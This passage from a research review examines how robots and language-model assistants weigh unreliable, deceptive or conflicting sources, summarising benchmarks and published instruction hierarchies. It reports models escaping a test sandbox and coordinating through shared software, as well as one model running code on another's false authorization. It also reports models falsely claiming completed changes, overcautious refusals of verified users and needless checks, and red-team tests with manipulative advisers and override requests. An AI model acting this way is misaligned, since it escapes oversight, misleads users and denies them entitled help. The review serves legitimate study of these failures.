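Suppose five people share a house with a robot, and one of them is a nurse who works nights and sleeps during the day. On 20 questions about when the robot may make noise, the nurse disagrees with the other four on 15. If the robot takes the majority's answers as correct, it scores the nurse as right 25% of the time and assigns a weight of −1.10. Because the weight is negative, the robot would treat the nurse's request for quiet as a reason to vacuum. If it uses one score per person for all topics, it would also be more likely to look for lost keys in a place the nurse has ruled out.

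A person with unusual preferences can give the same feedback as a liar, so the program of Hosseini and colleagues would reverse the feedback from both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that people who give feedback differ in their values as well as their expertise, attention and consistency. But the usual reliability parameter measures only how closely their choices follow a shared reward. Freedman and colleagues explicitly assume that all teachers want the same thing, and leave other cases to social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a group decision.

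*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines whether such disagreement is just carelessness. Annotators labeled social media posts as hateful, offensive or neither, and highlighted the words that led to their choice. The highlighted words overlapped about as much for pairs who chose different labels (an average of 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1) as for pairs who agreed (0.568). Annotators who disagreed had apparently read the same content and judged it differently. In cases of disagreement, three models' predictions matched the majority label about 70% of the time.

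The overlap is good evidence against careless reading, but it doesn't prove that the annotators had different values. Two people who find a post equally objectionable might understand the word "hateful" differently. Collecting more judgments can help somewhat, because random mistakes average out. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as more ratings were added, but a widely shared misconception would also persist.

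Using agreement scores to measure data quality can make the problem worse. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers label data, points out that the easiest way to raise such a score is to remove the people who disagree. One alternative it describes is jury learning, in which a developer chooses a panel with a particular mix of backgrounds and the system predicts how that panel would judge an item. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead estimates a separate right answer for each group, so it can give an annotator less weight for being inconsistent with their own group but not for belonging to a small one.

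The developer still has to decide which groups matter, and in the robot's house the nurse may be the only member of a group. Separate answers also make no sense for questions of fact, since the keys are in the same place for everybody. A robot would have to distinguish questions of fact from questions of preference before it scores anyone. It could then weigh statements about the keys by each person's accuracy, but it would need a rule about fairness or authority to decide when to vacuum.

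### What theory of mind adds to a score

The procedure of Dawid and Skene and the knowledge-and-intent model of children's trust both infer the truth and the informant's quality together. The trust values of Hosseini and colleagues distinguish the same kinds of informant as the knowledge-and-intent model: a helpful expert, someone who doesn't know and a hostile expert. But a trust value summarizes what a person has said in the past, while a model of the person's mind can also account for why they might be right or wrong now.

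In the example of the keys, suppose the robot knows that the mother was out when somebody tidied the house. Her record is still 90%, but on this question she may do no better than chance, so her weight should be zero. The probability that the uncle and the lodger are right is then 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, and the robot should go to the kitchen rather than to the hall, where it would have gone based on her record alone. A program like that of Beliaev and colleagues could learn to discount her in such situations after seeing enough of them, but a robot that understands that people don't know about things they haven't seen could do it the first time.

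The same understanding helps a robot recognize when one teacher is repeating another. A robot that heard the uncle tell the lodger where the keys were would know that their two statements come from one belief, which is easy to miss in counts of right and wrong answers. A robot that represents what people want separately from what they believe could also recognize that the nurse wants quiet and isn't mistaken.

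These advantages depend on information that is often missing. A company that collects judgments from hundreds of strangers online usually doesn't know what each of them has seen or wants, so a score may be the best it can do. A score is enough when the robot can check many answers, the questions stay similar and people don't change much, as in the Pac-Man experiments. In such cases, a model of people's minds adds more ways to be wrong. For example, if the robot had assumed, without knowing, that the mother had been out, when she had put the keys in the hall herself, it would have ignored its best adviser.

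## Tests of language-model assistants on unreliable and deceptive sources

The programs in the last section learned how far to trust people from a long list of their answers. An assistant built on a language model, such as a chatbot that can also send email and make purchases, usually has no such list. Suppose the father asks one to book a hotel. It reads his message, the hotel's own page, two reviews and a comment from a stranger who says the hotel has closed. These sources disagree, some of the people who wrote them want to sell something, and the assistant may never have seen any of them before. It also can't go and check, as the robot could with the desk.

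The assistant needs epistemic vigilance, which means checking both the source and the content of a message before believing it. In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for this, because anyone who depends on communication can be misinformed, by accident or on purpose. Whether it is worthwhile to check how competent other people are depends on the effort involved, but Sperber and colleagues think the risk of deception may make vigilance indispensable.

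Vigilance toward the source means asking whether the speaker is knowledgeable and well-meaning, while vigilance toward the content means asking whether the message is consistent with itself and with what the listener already knows. An assistant checks the source when it considers who wrote a comment about a hotel, and checks the content when it compares the comment with a review from last week. Children use both kinds of vigilance in the naming experiments. A child who knows that a ball is not a shoe can use a speaker's mistake to decide whom to believe about an object she has never seen.

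A good test has to include trustworthy sources as well as unreliable ones, because an assistant that believed no source would be as useless as one that believed them all.

### Sources with a known motive

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, began with a guessing game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue than yellow circles there were in a noisy picture, then saw another player's number and could revise their own. The models moved less toward a number the other player had offered as advice than toward an answer they had secretly seen. People do the same, which is sensible because an adviser may want to mislead, while nobody has a reason to fake an answer they think is private. But models that reasoned step by step before answering moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's number in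 three of four conditions, while people moved about a third of the way.

In the second experiment, someone recommended a product, a property or a treatment. The person could be anyone from a stranger to a romantic partner, and stood to earn between nothing and $1,000. Wu and colleagues compared the models' opinions with a formula for what a rational listener would conclude. It assumes that speakers weigh their own gain against the listener's:

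joint reward = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

Here λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruist. Suppose a phone would leave the buyer $50 worse off and earn the speaker $100. A speaker with a λ of 0.5 gets a joint reward of 25 from recommending it, and one with a λ of 0.8 gets −20. The break-even λ is 0.67, so only a speaker who cares a good deal about the buyer would not recommend the phone. If the commission were $10, the break-even λ would be 0.17, and a recommendation from almost anyone would be some evidence that the phone was good. Shafto and colleagues' model of children's trust treats an informant as either helpful or unhelpful, whereas this one allows degrees of goodwill and represents the speaker's financial incentive separately.

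The judgments of four leading models of the time correlated with the formula at between 0.79 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Correlations were lower for models trained to reason at length, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1 was advising a user instead of deciding for itself, its correlation fell from 0.79 to −0.14. The formula uses each model's own ratings of the speaker's goodwill and incentives, so the scores measure whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other, and a model could score well even if it judged people poorly.

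The third experiment used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. No correlation reached 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but the highest was 0.31. The models did worse on long advertisements than on short ones, which suggests that other details distracted them. The correlations may also have been low because every speaker was paid to praise a product. Motives therefore varied less than in the second experiment, and less variation tends to lower a correlation. These scores apply only to the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

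*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) describes testing the same ten models as Wu and colleagues on advice from language tutors. It shouldn't count as a replication of their study, because all 30 correlations it reports for the unaided models match theirs to three decimal places, which two different tasks could hardly produce.

### Partners with a track record

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, January 2026) reports the test most similar to the naming experiments. A model saw how two other models had answered five earlier questions, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. As the researchers define it, this record doesn't mark which answers were correct, so the model has to work out which of the two was right, as a child does when someone names a ball or a cup. The other two models then answered a new math or programming question,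 and the model being tested gave its own answer.

Zhou and colleagues trained two small models on this task, then swapped the partners' roles, so that the one with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave a right one. A model that relied on the record should have done far worse after the swap. When the partners showed their reasoning, accuracy was between 84% and 87% before the swap and between 81% and 89% after it, so the models had learned to ignore the record. This was reasonable, because a partner's reasoning can be better evidence than its reputation. But when both partners were wrong, accuracy fell to between 20% and 49%. When the partners gave only their answers, the swap lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points in three of four cases, which suggests that the record had some influence when the models had little other evidence.

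The researchers then split the task into two steps. The model first saw only the record and wrote a summary naming the more reliable partner. It then saw the new question with the summary in place of the record. When the researchers also rewarded naming the right partner, one of the small models answered every test question correctly if it could see the partners' reasoning.

Larger models could name the reliable partner more than 85% of the time without special training. In a harder version with four partners, three of them deceptive, Gemini 3 Pro's score on 40 science questions rose from 90% to 100%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 92.5% to 97.5%. The lower scores came from models that had no record, so the comparison doesn't show whether large models would ignore a record they were given. Relying on a record can also reduce accuracy. With the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more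 than 40% when the reliable partner was wrong. The block-building robot similarly did worse when its good partner turned bad.

In October 2026, Chu and Huang tested newer models on 324 scenarios with fallible partners (*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, 2026). In each scenario, a model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result, help the partner or take over. The instructions gave the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. They also wrote 36 pairs of histories to test whether a model changed its choice when, and only when, the evidence changed.

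| Model, October 2026 | All three decisions right | Both histories in a pair right | Paid a little now to learn about a partner, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 100% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 97.2% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 94.4% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 80.6% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 86.1% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 83.3% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 80.6% | 3 |

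The last column refers to scenarios like one in which two advisers suggest different routes. Reserving both routes costs slightly less at first than relying on one adviser (1.837 against 1.860), but it reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost of all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681.

Many of the errors came from too much caution. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test whose information was worth 0.046. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where it would have been better not to. After a partner's success, Sonnet and Gemini chose a contract with more protection than they needed, and after a failure they chose one with even more, so they responded to the evidence but were too cautious to begin with. Giving the models the exact probability that a partner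 was reliable didn't help much. It corrected four of GPT-6 Luna's six errors on one set of scenarios but introduced three new ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score is good evidence that language models have no general inability to calibrate trust. But the task was easier than judging real informants, who don't come with a list of probabilities, and most of the partners in it were fallible rather than hostile.

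### Harmful advice during a task

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that carry viruses, choosing the best deal among listings that include a scam, and choosing which of four changes to a program repairs a security flaw. The websites, scams and viruses were real, though the researchers had another model write the code. GPT-5 acted as an adviser. It had the solution and was instructed either to help the tested models or to mislead them. They were told only that an external adviser was making suggestions. The paper was first posted in February 2026, and the figures here come from its October revision.

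The six models used as agents included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5. On their own, they solved about 71% of the tasks on average. With helpful advice they solved 91%, and with harmful advice about 31%, a drop of 40.6 points from working alone. Being good at a task did not reliably protect a model from bad advice about it. Harmful advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. Comparisons between models are very rough because there were only four website tasks and ten of each other kind, but every model's score fell a lot.

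The researchers also had the models rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Harmful advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can tell good advice from bad but are too trusting to do so unless asked. The averages only partly support this, because they don't show that a model gave a low rating to the same advice it followed. The model may have misjudged some harmful advice both when following it and when rating it.

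They tried two remedies. One was a sentence in the instructions warning that advice could be helpful or manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, splits the work into separate queries. One query picks out the action the adviser wants, a second rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. A formula then updates the adviser's score, λ:

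new λ = old λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − old λ)

Here *v* is the rating and *P* is the probability that the adviser is helpful, calculated from the old λ and *v* using Bayes' rule. The agent follows the advice only if λ is higher than its own estimated success rate.

The table shows the average share of tasks solved, worked out from the changes that Robinson and colleagues report.

| | Harmful advice | Helpful advice |
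|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

By Robinson and colleagues' own figures, the harness keeps about 3 of the 20 points gained from good advice, although they write that it keeps most of the benefit. With the harness, the agents do roughly as well as they would with no adviser. This happens because of how the formula updates λ. If λ starts at 0.5, a rating of 0.8 makes *P* equal to 0.9 and raises λ to 0.66. The agent estimates its own success rate at around 0.7, so it ignores the advice. In tasks with a single decision, it would follow the advice only if the rating were about 0.9 or more. The harness is therefore a good defense for an agent that is already competent but of little use to one that needs help.

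The revised paper also describes an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and used shared software as a message board. One model had reasoned that it should not harm real systems. Another then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first model mistook this for authorization, which the other had no right to give, and ran the code.

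### Impossible statistics

An assistant that can't judge its sources can still check whether what they say makes sense. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, with over a million trials on six models. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, backed up their claim.

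In one version, the analyst reported a survey of 2,400 customers with a 95% confidence interval (a range that indicates how precise an estimate is) of 74.97% to 75.03%. This is impossible because a survey of that size would give an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%, and one as narrow as the analyst reported would require about eight million customers. The other impossible figures were harder to spot. One was an advertising trial result that was too statistically significant for the trial's design, and the other was an implausibly strong correlation between disease in wastewater and disease in clinics.

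To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley calculated how far the model's estimate moved from the other sources toward the analyst:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

In one trial, the other sources' estimates averaged about 82% and the analyst's was 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the narrow interval suspicious but still settled on 52% to 55%, which is 80% to 90% of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's estimate.

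When nobody else agreed with the analyst, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. Technical jargon that didn't suit the problem added almost nothing, so scientific language alone did not sway the models. In the same situation, the models named the analyst as the most credible source in 76% to 100% of trials with impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst gave only a figure.

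Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. Their results by subject are more mixed. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence for three kinds of statistics, with the same description of method each time.

| Model | Customers: none | Customers: valid | Customers: impossible | Disease: none | Disease: valid | Disease: impossible |
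|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| Qwen 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |

When the question was about customers, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave a claim with the impossible interval no more weight than one with no statistics. Pradhan and Goley say a rational agent should do this. In the advertising case, the models identified the flaw at most 23% of the time even when they saw the claim alone, so they had little ability to detect it. The disease question best supports Pradhan and Goley's conclusion. Five of the six models identified that flaw at least 75% of the time in isolation, yet the impossible figure carried more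 weight than a valid one. Even this result calls for caution, because the instructions for the isolated test asked for a statistical review, and the models then found fault with every claim, including the valid ones.

The models sometimes noticed the flaw while combining sources. In the customer question, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those trials.

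Pradhan and Goley also tried giving the models instructions, including a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for. They report that this only made models skeptical of everything. That seems too harsh, because the checklist widened the gap between trust in valid and impossible statistics in all six models. Opus's influence score, for example, fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones, so the gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22. In some models, trust in both kinds of statistics went up. The checklist is not a practical defense, however, because it names the flaws in advance.

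### Corrections and pressure from users

Tests of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, often count only how frequently a model gives up a correct answer. A model that never changes its answer would therefore score perfectly, even if it rejected valid corrections. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (October 2026), Basta, Haghighi and colleagues also counted how often models accepted valid corrections. They first found questions that each model answered consistently, some rightly and some wrongly. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

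They summarized the results with two numbers from signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. *H* is how often the model gives in to a user who is right, *F* is how often it gives in to one who is wrong, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A model that gives in to 80% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong has a discrimination of 1.68 and a bias of 0. A model that gives in to 50% and 5% has almost the same discrimination, 1.64, but its bias of 0.82 means that it gives in less often to both groups.

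The two newest models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, gave in to wrong users at most 25% of the time and had discrimination scores between 1.5 and 1.8. The three Ministral models gave in to wrong users 53% to 81% of the time, depending on the kind of pressure, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 55% to 97% of the time, with discrimination scores below 0.9. Llama 3.3 almost always gave in, whether the user was right or wrong. All five of these older or smaller models accepted at least 79% of valid corrections. The GPT-6 models accepted fewer, so some of their resistance to wrong users also led them to reject users who were right.

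When users cited a textbook, five of the seven models became more likely to give in, and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones, although they could not look the book up. But Basta and colleagues used real textbooks when the user was right and invented ones when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized a real title had an extra clue that the user was right. More forceful wording had little effect, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in. Children were more divided when they met a confident speaker with a bad record.

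In a second study, the models worked as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only if the system had confirmed the user's identity. Five models, including Llama, never broke this rule in the 960 conversations each had without valid confirmation. Ministral 3B broke it in 58 of 672, and in 45 of those cases the user had claimed some authority. A model that gives way in an argument may therefore still follow a clear rule, particularly when a trusted message establishes whether the rule applies. Ministral 8B also made the opposite error with users whose identity the system had confirmed, refusing half of them and falsely telling another fifth that it had made the change.

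Instructing a model to change its answer only for reasons it could check had much the same effect as the warning in Robinson and colleagues' experiment. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced the share of wrong users Llama gave in to from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced the share of valid corrections Llama accepted from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also gave in less to both wrong and correct users, and it got no better at telling them apart.

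### How the designs compare with the children's experiments

The table sets these tests beside the two main kinds of experiment with children.

| Test | Earlier record of the source | The source's intent | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, naming objects | Three or four answers | Not mentioned | Judgment of the speaker, and name accepted |
| Children, hidden sticker | Videos of earlier advice | Shown by the informant's reactions | Judgment of the informant, and box chosen |
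| Wu and colleagues | None | Stated | Opinion of the product |
| Zhou and colleagues | Five answers | Not stated | Partner named, and answer given |
| Chu and Huang | Stated odds, then results | Rarely relevant | Action chosen |
| Robinson and colleagues | None before the task | Hidden | Rating of the advised action, and action chosen |
| Pradhan and Goley | None | Conflicts of interest disclosed in some trials | Most credible source, and estimate |
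| Basta and colleagues | None | Hidden | Whether the answer changed |

Only Zhou and colleagues gave their models anything like a familiarization phase. In most of the other tests, a model has to judge a stranger by a claimed identity or by the message itself, and the experiments with children offer little evidence about such judgments. Robinson and colleagues' task is closer to the one in which Mou and colleagues sent a well-informed stranger to invite children to a car. The agents in *Under the Influence* got at most a warning that the advice might be manipulative, whereas Mascaro and Sperber told children that an informant was a liar.

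The tests with models also provide little evidence about how far a source's good record should extend. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (November 2026), a study of how language models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony, reviews evidence that children don't assume an expert in one subject knows about another, though they do generalize from incompetence in one subject to others. Children also distinguish someone who was right alone from someone who was right with help. Chu and Huang built this distinction into 28 of their scenarios, in which a partner stops receiving help.

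The scores may already be out of date for the most capable systems. The October 2026 tests included GPT-6 Luna, but none of these studies covers the strongest models available by December.

### Whether the models resemble three-year-olds

The 3-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's experiment could say which speaker was bad at answering questions, but they learned new words as readily from her as from the other speaker. Robinson and colleagues' agents gave harmful advice a low rating but often followed it anyway. Pradhan and Goley's models could identify a statistic as false and still treat the person who reported it as credible. All three results may reflect the same gap between spotting a bad source and discounting it.

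One difference is that the children had noticed something about a person but failed to apply it to a claim they couldn't check, while the models could have recognized that the claim itself was bad. Three-year-olds do well when they can check a claim, even one from their own teacher. In this respect, the agents that followed advice they would have rated as harmful did worse than the children.

The models also gave their two answers in separate conversations, with no memory of one in the other. A child watches the speakers and answers both questions in one sitting, so she presumably still knows who was wrong when she chooses a name. Pradhan and Goley looked inside two of their models for a signal that separated valid statistics from impossible ones. They found it when the claim stood alone, but when the claim was part of a four-way disagreement, the signal's accuracy was close to chance. Their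 method could have missed a signal, but if there was none, these models had failed to check the statistic rather than ignored the result of a check. The closest match to the children's behavior was the minority of trials in which a model questioned the figure in its reasoning but still endorsed it.

The adviser also makes a difference, because the children heard a made-up word, while the agents got tailored arguments from a capable model that had the right answer and was trying to hide it. Many adults would follow advice like that.

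The models sometimes trust too little as well as too much. Pasquini and colleagues suggested that 3-year-olds start out trusting everyone, which doesn't describe a model that pays for checks it doesn't need or refuses half of its verified customers. Children also close the gap by about age four or five, but the models show no comparable progression. The reasoning models in Wu and colleagues' study did worse than simpler ones, and in October 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol outscored GPT-6 Luna.

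A fairer comparison would run the whole naming experiment, almost unchanged, in one conversation. Because the names would be made up, the model could judge them only by the speakers' records. If the model passed, it could then be tested, as with the robots, with a speaker who makes mistakes only while blindfolded, to see whether it was reasoning about what the speakers knew.

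## How deployed assistants rank people who disagree

The models in the last section had to judge their sources from whatever evidence they had. Deployed assistants have less discretion when people give them conflicting instructions, because the companies that deploy them publish rules that rank people by role, regardless of how often each person has been right.

### Rank by role

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Every instruction has a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The table lists the levels from highest to lowest, with examples of what each might contain if a household robot ran on such a model.

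| Level | Where it comes from | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, fixed for every product | Never help anyone build a weapon |
| System | OpenAI, adjustable for a product or a user's age | Use the settings for teenagers |
| Developer | The company that builds the product | Let only the account holder change the door code |
| User | Whoever is talking to the robot | "Bring me my coat" |
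| Guideline | OpenAI, a default that gives way even to hints | Don't swear |
| No authority | Quoted text, images, files, web pages | A note on the fridge that says "unlock the door" |

In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer of a tutoring app tells the model to give hints instead of solutions. A student who tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem should still get hints. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the order of the levels in either update.

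The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 names three kinds of principal, meaning someone the assistant acts for: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. According to its chapter *Understanding Principals*, each kind warrants different treatment and trust, and Anthropic has the most authority. The chapter ties that authority to the company's official decision-making, so an employee making a private request presumably doesn't have it.

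OpenAI says its levels allow for a small set of rules that users and developers cannot override and a larger set of defaults that they can.

### Claims the assistant cannot check

An assistant often knows nothing about a user except what the user types. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions. If someone says they run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the model should list some, even though it can't verify the claim, but it should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting. OpenAI admits that a thief could misuse the list, but considers it impractical to withhold all knowledge that might have a bad use.

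Some rules hold whatever the user claims. OpenAI's model should not write political persuasion tailored to a particular person, even if a user describes himself and asks it to change his mind, because he could be describing someone he wants to manipulate. In the terms of Shafto and colleagues' model of children's trust, OpenAI sets a high prior for users' helpfulness and limits the damage when that prior is wrong.

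### Several users with the same rank

The levels don't separate two people in the same role. Under the *Model Spec*, a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one at the same level. That makes sense when one person changes their mind, but if a mother and her son are both users, the model would follow whoever spoke last. OpenAI also tells its models to look for conflicts, to consider what everyone involved plausibly wants, and to ask before taking a step with serious consequences when an instruction seems out of place. A model that followed all this guidance would often ask instead of obeying the last speaker. A developer could also rank the family members in its own instructions.

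OpenAI piloted group chats in which friends, relatives or coworkers could talk to ChatGPT together. It kept each person's individual ChatGPT memory out of the group. Nobody has been able to start or join a group chat since July 9, 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it was closing the feature to keep the product simple, so the closure isn't evidence that the assistant handled disagreements badly.

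Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on serving several people at once. They describe the problem as choosing the action *a* that maximizes a weighted sum:

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Here *U* measures how good the action is for each person, and *w* is that person's priority, which somebody has to set from outside. The action must also follow the rules about rank and privacy.

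In one task, simulated employees with different ranks made requests, some of which conflicted. The model had to follow the higher-ranking person in a conflict and put the organization's interests above personal side requests. The researchers scored its choice of requests as follows:

score = 2 × (valid requests accepted) / (requests accepted + valid requests)

Suppose three of four requests are valid, and a model accepts two of them plus the invalid one. It scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 67%. The researchers also measured how well models carried out requests, with and without a conflict. In another task, the model had to guard confidential information that only some people were entitled to see. The table gives the percentages for five of the models.

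| Model | Choice of requests | Carried out, no conflict | Carried out, conflict | Kept information private | Helped authorized people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 94.2 | 86.8 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 69.5 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 72.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 86 | 62 | 88.8 | 85.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.1 | 64 | 50 | 92.2 | 94.8 |

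Nearly every model was less accurate when people disagreed, even though the models could see each person's rank. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Newer models were not always better at choosing which requests to accept. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5%, while its successor GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1%. A low score can come from refusing valid requests as well as from accepting invalid ones.

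The benchmark measures whether a model obeys a ranking, not whether the ranking leads to good decisions. Yang and colleagues say their fixed hierarchy isn't a recommendation. They want authority to come from explicit grounds such as ownership, delegation or consent, and they want users to be able to contest decisions.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies a related problem with 75 tasks in which an assistant represents one person while dealing with another party, such as a vendor. Whose side to take is less clear for a family robot, which is supposed to serve everyone in the house.

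### Weights that come from a record

Patacchiola and Cangelosi suggested in 2016 that a robot could learn such priorities. If several people gave it commands at once, it could weight each person's command by how reliable that person had been. The log-odds weights from the car keys example show how this could work.

The main argument for learned trust is that people's roles say little about how accurate they are. If the account holder keeps misremembering when the plumber is due, a robot that knows only her rank has no reason to doubt her. A robot that keeps a record of who has been right would notice her mistakes and could phone the plumber to check. It could also learn that a child with no authority is the most reliable source on the cat.

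Supporters of fixed roles can reply that people need to know in advance whose instructions the robot will follow. Fixed roles also prevent anyone from raising their rank by answering easy questions, and they stop the robot from reducing a person's say in their own home because of its estimate of their reliability, which may be wrong. For example, Patacchiola's word-learning robot would trust a daughter less for correctly telling it that a bottle contains bleach.

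Roles are hard to exploit only if the assistant knows who is speaking. The interfaces Yang and colleagues tested had no separate channel for each user, so the researchers put everyone's words into a single message with names attached. A model that reads "Mother:" has only that label to identify the speaker. The researchers therefore recommend checking authorization outside the model. Basta and colleagues' customer-support test also suggests that this helps, since most of their models kept to a rule that depended on the system confirming a user's identity.

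### A tablet and a locked door

Suppose a mother, her ten-year-old son and his grandmother, who has memory loss, live with a robot. The robot needs to know whether the grandmother has taken today's tablet. The son says she took it at lunch. The mother, who is at work, says the grandmother hasn't taken it, because she normally takes it with dinner. The grandmother also says she hasn't.

On yes-or-no questions about the day's events, the son has been right 90% of the time, the mother 80% and the grandmother 60%. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the three make their mistakes independently, the probability that she has taken the tablet is:

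(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.072 / 0.120 = 0.6

The son is therefore more likely to be right than the two adults who contradict him. If the robot also considers that the mother was out at lunchtime and is only describing the usual routine, it should leave her out of the calculation, which raises the probability that he is right to 0.86. The mother's rank isn't evidence about the tablet. The robot should look in the tablet box before deciding whether to bring another, because a second dose could be dangerous and a short delay usually isn't.

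Later, the grandmother asks the robot to unlock the front door so she can visit her sister across the road. The mother has told it to keep the door locked until she gets home. The son says to let his grandmother go.

If the robot weights these commands by the same records, the son's counts for 2.20, the mother's for 1.39 and the grandmother's for 0.41. The son and grandmother want the door open, and their combined weight of 2.60 exceeds the mother's, so the robot unlocks it. If the son had wanted it locked, he and his mother would have outvoted the grandmother by 3.58 to 0.41. In both cases, the ten-year-old son decides whether his grandmother may leave the house, because his command has the most weight, which he earned by correctly remembering what happened at lunch.

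None of the three records shows who may decide. The grandmother is an adult, and memory loss doesn't automatically take away her right to go out. The mother may have legal authority over some of the grandmother's affairs, or the grandmother may have agreed to the locked door while she was thinking clearly. A fixed ranking would at least mean that the son doesn't decide, but one that put the mother first would keep the door locked whether or not she was entitled to ask for that. There should also be a rule that nobody in the family can override, such as unlocking the door in a fire.

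The records are still useful because a good decision depends on facts. If the son says that his great-aunt is at home and expecting a visit, the robot can call the mother, pass this on and add that he is usually right about such things. If he says "Mum told me she can go", his record makes it more likely that his mother said so, but the permission is hers to give, so the robot should ask her. Unlocking the door could do a lot of harm if he were wrong, whereas fetching a coat on his word would do little.

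### People who earn trust in order to misuse it

Someone who wants the robot to believe an important lie could first give it true answers about things that don't matter. If the robot counts right and wrong answers, starting each count at one, then after 20 right answers and no wrong ones it estimates a 21/22 chance, or about 0.95, that the next answer will be right. The robot can't predict the first lie from this record, and if it never forgets old answers, it may be slow to react to later lies.

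A designer can reply that trust should never be the only safeguard when a lot is at stake. If *p* is the probability that a statement is true, the robot should check it whenever:

(1 − p) × cost of being wrong > cost of checking

If a mistake would be 100 times as bad as having to check, the robot should keep checking until *p* reaches 0.99. By the counting rule, that takes 98 right answers in a row. A patient liar could manage that, especially with easy questions, since a liar loses nothing by telling the truth about where the remote control is. The robot should therefore also keep separate counts for trivial and serious matters.

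Fixed roles don't remove this risk. A dishonest carer with a legitimate account has the same authority on the first day as an honest one, and keeps it until a person notices the dishonesty. A record might at least show that the carer's claims about the tablets don't match the number left in the box.

### People who err through illness or age

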